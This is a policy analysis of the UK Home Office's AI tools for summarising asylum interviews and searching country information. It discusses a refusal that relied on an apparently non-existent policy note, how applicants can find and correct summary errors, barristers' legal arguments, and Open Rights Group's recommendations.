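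When the case reached the Upper Tribunal, nobody could find the note in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it had existed. On 14 July the judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed". The judge added that the references to it "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence" and might be a hallucination, which would be "an extremely serious failing", but did not treat this as proven. The legal conclusion did not depend on whether AI was used. The judge compared the use of a non-existent document to reliance on "bogus evidence" and found a serious procedural irregularity.

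The Home Office first directed inquiries to an archive that did not contain the note. It later produced a different document, an unpublished internal note never disclosed in the proceedings. This note did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for women escaping violent husbands or forced marriages. It stated that child marriage was still widespread and that Moroccan law did not explicitly criminalise marital rape. The real document was therefore much more favourable to the woman than the one in the refusal letter.

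A Home Office spokesperson did not directly address the judge's remarks about AI, but said the department assesses every application individually using the latest available evidence. The woman's case was ongoing at the end of July, so she could still win or lose on other grounds.

No published account links the missing note to ACS or APS. ACS is an unlikely source because it summarises interviews. The timing makes APS doubtful too. In the two Iraqi cases above with public dates, about 14 and 20 months passed between the refusal and the First-tier Tribunal's hearing or decision. If the Moroccan case took a similar time, the Home Office refused the claim before it gave APS to all caseworkers in July 2025. APS also searches real CPINs, so an entirely invented note would be more surprising from APS than from a general chatbot without access to them. A caseworker could also have made the mistake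 without using AI.

A Canadian ruling shows that this last possibility is realistic. Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports that Canada's refugee board took away a man's refugee status in 2024 because of a Hungarian conviction for harassing his ex-partner. The board quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently treated criminal harassment as a serious non-political crime. In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, Judge Angus Grant found that the quotation did not appear in the court's rulings and sent the case back. The proceedings did not address whether AI was involved, and the man's lawyer thought carelessness was the more likely cause.

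Grant also explained that forgetting to cite a genuine ruling would not have mattered, but the invented quotation answered the central question in the case, whether the crime was serious. The missing Moroccan note likewise answered the question of state protection. Neither the official who refused the claim nor the first judge noticed that it was missing, although either could have looked for it among the CPINs that the Home Office publishes online. An omission from an interview summary would be harder to catch because there would be no reference to look up.

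### How many decisions could change: a hypothetical calculation

In its published findings, Open Rights Group does not identify any decision that either tool changed, and EIN mentions none in its account of the full report. The group warns that the Home Office's approach "could have catastrophic consequences" and asks for mitigation measures for affected applicants, though it cannot say who they are. The lack of a known case is not very reassuring, because the Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses the tools.

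A hypothetical calculation can at least show what an estimate would require. For 1,000 claims in which caseworkers use an ACS summary, the number of changed decisions is:

1,000 × share of summaries that are faulty × share of faults the caseworker misses × share of missed faults that concern a decisive fact

In this section, a fact is decisive if the result would have been different had the caseworker understood it correctly. The three scenarios below are illustrations, and only the first is supported by any data.

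| Hypothetical, per 1,000 claims | Low | Middle | High | Is the number known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 150 | 150 | 220 | Only from the sample of 203 |
| Share missed by the caseworker | 10% | 30% | 60% | No |
| Share of those that concern a decisive fact | 5% | 10% | 20% | No |
| Changed decisions | 0.75 | 4.5 | 26 | No |

If every one of the 7,800 cases a month estimated above included a summary, these rates would mean roughly 6, 35 or 206 changed decisions a month. The highest result is 35 times the lowest, mostly because of the two unknown shares, which together multiply the result by 24. The failure rate, which ORG and the Home Office have argued about most, has the least effect on this estimate. Raising it from 15% to 22% increases the result by less than half.

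The true number could also fall below this range if caseworkers check decisive facts more carefully than minor ones. It could exceed the range because the calculation leaves out APS and summaries that passed the specialists' marking despite an important omission. The total would include wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals.

The Home Office could replace the two guesses with evidence with fairly little work. It knows which 45 summaries failed the first check, so officials could compare the decisions in those cases with the transcripts and see whether any decision depended on the fault. That would measure the last two shares together. Forty-five cases would give only a rough answer. If officials found no changed decisions, the true rate among faulty summaries could still be as high as one in 15. At a failure rate of 15%, that would mean up to ten changed decisions per 1,000 claims,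 which would rule out the high scenario.

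## Whether an applicant can find and correct an error

Applicants know what they told the interviewer, so they are well placed to notice when a summary leaves something out. The Home Office gives them the interview transcript to correct, but not the summary that ACS produces from it.

### Correcting the transcript

At the end of the substantive interview, the interviewer must ask whether the applicant wants to add or clarify anything. An official gives the applicant a printed transcript after an in-person interview, and the department emails one after a video interview, within seven days where possible. Angela Eagle, then the asylum minister, told Parliament in June 2025 that applicants are also invited to make any necessary clarifications.

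An applicant who finds a mistake should act quickly, because the caseworker may decide the claim after a final check of the country information if nobody asks for time to send more information. If the applicant or their lawyer does ask, the caseworker agrees a reasonable deadline and records it. The applicant or lawyer can ask in writing for an extension.

Checking a long transcript is hard for someone who doesn't read English. Officials read it back only in exceptional circumstances, and they may not play the recording. *Claim asylum in the UK*, the government's online guide, says applicants will receive a copy of the recording, but the department instructs staff to send one only on request. A lawyer with access to the department's online portal receives it there. An applicant without a lawyer could therefore wait for a copy without knowing they have to request it.

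The transcript may also be incomplete. *Asylum interviews in the UK*, a University of Birmingham pilot study, says that some applicants receive the caseworker's notes instead of a full verbatim record.

If the caseworker runs ACS before a correction arrives, the summary will still contain the original mistake. The department may require a new summary after every correction, but outsiders cannot tell, because Alsherif and Deen found in June 2026 that it had published no operating procedure for either tool.

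### The summary applicants don't see

Anna Turley, the current minister, wrote in August that applicants are "not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim", as Illingworth reports. Open Rights Group's legal opinion quotes an earlier FOI response in which the department gave its reason, describing ACS as an additional aid that does not remove the requirement for the caseworker to review the full transcript.

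The department lets applicants correct the transcript because a wrong record could mislead the caseworker. A wrong summary could do the same, but applicants don't see it. Even if the caseworker decides from the transcript, this puts applicants at a disadvantage if the summary changes how the caseworker reads it.

If the Home Office showed applicants the summary, many would need a translation, and their comments could delay decisions by far more than the 23 minutes that ACS saved in the pilot. But the summary is short and could go out with the transcript. The man in the invented interview would probably see at once that his leaflets were missing. The barristers add that disclosure would let outsiders judge how well the tool identifies important facts. Applicants' corrections would not give a complete error rate, though, because few people would report a mistake that helped their claim.

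Caseworkers can already catch some errors by writing to the applicant after the interview about an apparent contradiction. If the caseworker asked the man why he had placed his second detention in June, before the election, he could point to his actual words. But caseworkers don't have to write, and they would have no reason to ask about leaflets they had not noticed.

### Asking for one's own data

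Under UK data protection law, people can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. An interview summary is personal data, and it may well include information about the applicant's politics, religion or sexual orientation, which the law protects more strictly. An applicant could ask for the ACS summary, the date the caseworker generated it, and any score an SME gave it.

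A request might also reveal what the caseworker asked APS, since the department logs every question. This would work only if the log links the question to the claim, because a general question about police protection in a country is not in itself information about the applicant.

The department can refuse some requests under an immigration exemption, but only if disclosure would be likely to prejudice immigration control or related investigations. The barristers could not foresee how the exemption could apply to ACS. The department might argue that disclosing summaries would help people work out the prompt, which it wants to keep secret. That seems a weak reason to withhold a summary of an applicant's own account. A more basic problem would arise if the department had not kept the summary, because it would then have nothing to disclose.

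Organisations normally have a month to answer a request, and longer if it is complex. An applicant who asks only after a refusal may get the summary too late to use in preparing an appeal. The law also lets people have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, so the man could ask the department to add his leaflets. Correcting the summary would not reverse a refusal, but the faulty version could be useful evidence on appeal.

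Few applicants will make such a request if they don't know the summary exists. Pete Wishart, a Scottish National Party MP quoted in Open Rights Group's *New report*, argued that people who suspect an AI mistake need to know that officials used AI and need a chance to challenge its output.

### What an appeal can repair

On appeal, a First-tier Tribunal judge hears the evidence afresh and decides whether the applicant needs protection. The man could tell the judge about his leaflets and point to page 38 of the transcript. An appeal can therefore repair the harm from a faulty summary even if nobody discovers the fault.

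The refusal letter may contain clues to an error. If it criticises the man for not producing hospital records, he can reply that he never mentioned a hospital. If it says he gave June 2022 as a definite date, he can show that he said he wasn't sure. But if the letter doesn't mention the leaflets, the caseworker may have missed them or thought them unimportant. A lawyer who compared the letter with the transcript would probably notice the omission, but an applicant without a lawyer might not.

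The judge reads the refusal letter too and can repeat its mistakes, as the first judge did in the Moroccan case. The judge may never learn that an AI summary misled the caseworker, because the appeal is about whether the applicant needs protection, not how the caseworker prepared the decision. Even if the applicant won, the Home Office would then not find out that its tool had failed.

For the same reason, the success rate of appeals is weak evidence about the tools. Judges allow appeals for many reasons, and concern about Home Office decisions is much older than ACS. Pickup and Nollet report that in 2017 the UN refugee agency noted that both the number of appeals and their success rate had risen, and took this as a sign that decisions still needed to improve.

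Appeals are also slow and expensive. In two of the Iraqi cases above, applicants waited more than a year for a hearing or decision. The barristers cite a report in *The Times* that each appeal costs around £4,000. Saving 23 minutes on each of 1,000 claims would free about 383 hours. At an assumed cost of £30 per caseworker hour, that time is worth about £11,500, less than the cost of three extra appeals.

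The government's Immigration and Asylum Bill could weaken this safeguard. Amnesty UK has warned that it "would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions", according to an EIN headline. The government's proposed appeals body would be more likely to catch a faulty summary if it questioned applicants in person and looked at all the evidence again. If it mainly reviewed the caseworker's reasoning, it could easily miss the same facts as the caseworker.

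### The barristers' legal arguments

Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the legal opinion that ORG published in March 2026. It is advice to a client, not a ruling. The Home Office had no chance to argue its case, and the barristers had only public information. They finished the opinion on 22 February, about two months before ACS went live.

Their strongest argument concerns procedural fairness. They reason that the standard of fairness is higher when a decision can have grave consequences, and a wrongful refusal can send someone back to persecution. They conclude that common law (the law judges develop through their rulings) gives applicants a right to know that the department is using AI and how, and to receive the summaries. They apply this most firmly to ACS because applicants can correct a summary of their own words. They say the failure to inform applicants "is likely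 to be unlawful".

The Home Office could reply that caseworkers have always made private notes and that fairness does not normally require it to disclose them. But a caseworker's notes record what they understood from the evidence, whereas an AI summary can shape that understanding before they read the transcript. A court would probably want to know how much caseworkers rely on the summaries.

The barristers make a related argument about the duty to consider all the relevant evidence. They accept that a caseworker who properly considers the complete transcript and country documents does not breach this duty, but they had seen no clear guidance requiring caseworkers to do so. Norris later confirmed that such a rule exists for the applicant's evidence, but did not explain how the department would enforce it.

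The barristers also see a significant risk that decisions based on the summaries will contain "material errors of fact", meaning mistakes important enough to make a decision unlawful. They relied on the ACS rejection rate and the APS survey from the pilots. Both are weak evidence, because caseworkers never used the rejected summaries and only about two people in the survey doubted APS. The barristers also wrongly assumed that APS gave no references. The 22% failure rate for ACS in live use, which came out later, would support their argument better. But an applicant would still have to show that a mistake affected the decision in their own case, which is difficult without the summary.

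According to the opinion, the department also had a duty to make adequate enquiries before adopting the tools. The barristers think it needed to find out how often both tools were wrong, whether they affected the quality of decisions or disadvantaged particular groups, and whether something other than AI would have worked. They would also require continuous monitoring after the rollout. The SMEs' checks partly do this for ACS, but the department is in a weaker position on APS because expert testing has ended.

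#### Data protection and equality

Data protection law requires personal data to be accurate and organisations to be open about how they use it. The barristers argue that the department will breach the law if ACS produces inaccurate summaries, if nobody tells applicants about the tool, or if applicants cannot see and correct its output. The first point may be too strong, because the law requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. A court might therefore look at how the department searches for errors instead of treating every wrong date as a breach. The complaint about openness could apply to everyone whose interview ACS has summarised, even if the summary is accurate.

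The equality argument concerns the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics such as race, sex or disability. In a 2020 case about police facial recognition, the Court of Appeal confirmed that the duty applies to the process a public body follows, not the outcome. A department can therefore break it by failing to investigate possible discrimination, even if its tool turns out to treat everyone equally.

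The barristers wrote that unless they saw the Home Office's equality impact assessment, they could not be satisfied that it had met this duty. They did not conclude that it had broken the duty. Alsherif and Deen went further and wrote that the department cannot demonstrate compliance without such an assessment. But the department did assess the pilots, and it could show a court an assessment it has not published. Those assessments may still have been inadequate, because the ACS pilot was too small to test for differences between all groups.

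#### Whether the tools are unlawful

The barristers described the department's failure to inform applicants as "likely to be unlawful". In October, Open Rights Group overstated their opinion by writing that they had found the same of the department's failure to follow the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, the government's AI guidance, and to align with its legal obligations. The barristers thought it unlikely that the department had a direct legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole, although they expected courts to consider it when deciding what was reasonable and fair.

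Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the UK to assess rigorously whether someone would face torture or inhuman treatment on return. The barristers thought some use of AI in asylum cases could be compatible with this duty if a person made the decision and there were proper safeguards, including "a robust appeals process". If the Bill weakened appeals, their argument against the tools would become stronger.

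Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* says the opinion opened the way to legal challenges by applicants who believe officials used AI in their cases. The group's October findings still rely on the opinion and cite no court ruling on either tool. A successful ordinary appeal would not necessarily produce such a ruling, because the judge can grant protection without deciding whether the Home Office should have disclosed the summary.

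### What the department has told the public

The Home Office carried out data protection and equality impact assessments for the pilots, but refused in July 2025 to publish them because the tools were at an early stage. In April 2026 Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, told Parliament that the department had not yet confirmed whether it would publish the data protection assessments. By October the department had released them only in redacted form, according to Open Rights Group, and had not published the updated equality assessments.

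These documents could help applicants. A full data protection assessment should explain what the tool does with an interview and what risks the department identified. If it also stated how long the department keeps the summaries, a lawyer would know whether it was still worth requesting a copy.

Neither tool appears on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub, the government's public register of algorithms. Illingworth found only one Home Office entry, for a tool that handles visitor visa applications, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had all registered their summarising tools. The department says that development began before registration became mandatory and that the records "are being completed retrospectively". This could explain a delay, but all caseworkers had been using APS for more than a year. A register entry would help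 lawyers understand the tools, but applicants could not learn from it whether a caseworker had used one in their case.

Under the AI Playbook, departments should be open about where they use AI, test tools fully before deployment and check them regularly afterwards. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed, after a parliamentary question in April 2026, that it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and cited the pilots in its explanation. The pilots finished before the Playbook came out in February 2025, but the Home Office began rolling out APS five months after publication and ACS more than a year after. The department also had official advice to follow during the pilots, because the Playbook replaced earlier government guidance on generative AI.

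### Open Rights Group's four recommendations

Open Rights Group's first recommendation is that the Home Office suspend both tools and introduce mitigation measures for affected applicants. Suspension would protect people still waiting for a decision, provided that caseworkers also stopped using existing summaries. People who have already been refused would have to rely on the mitigation measures, which the published recommendation does not specify. The Home Office could start by telling refused applicants whether a caseworker had used ACS and sending them the summary. It could also review any refusals among the 45 cases whose summaries failed the SMEs' first check, without waiting for applicants to find the mistakes.

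The second recommendation is an independent evaluation and audit of both tools in live use, with published results. If the auditors found that ACS often left out a certain kind of fact, lawyers could look for that omission in their clients' cases, though the audit would not by itself correct anyone's decision. The auditors could help more directly if they traced faulty summaries to the decisions and told the department which claims to reopen.

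Third, the group wants the Home Office to request an inspection by the chief inspector of borders and immigration. An inspection may happen even without a request. Bot Mutiny, citing *WIRED*, reports that the inspectorate asked ORG for more information while choosing its topics for next year. The inspectorate said it was aware of concerns about the tools but could not confirm any topic before publishing its plans. An inspection could show how caseworkers use the summaries, but the inspector makes recommendations to the Home Secretary and cannot overturn a refusal.

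The fourth recommendation would allow AI in asylum decisions only after proper consultation and in full compliance with the law and human rights principles. This would mainly benefit future applicants, but a consultation could also help people already affected if it led the Home Office to disclose old summaries as well as new ones.
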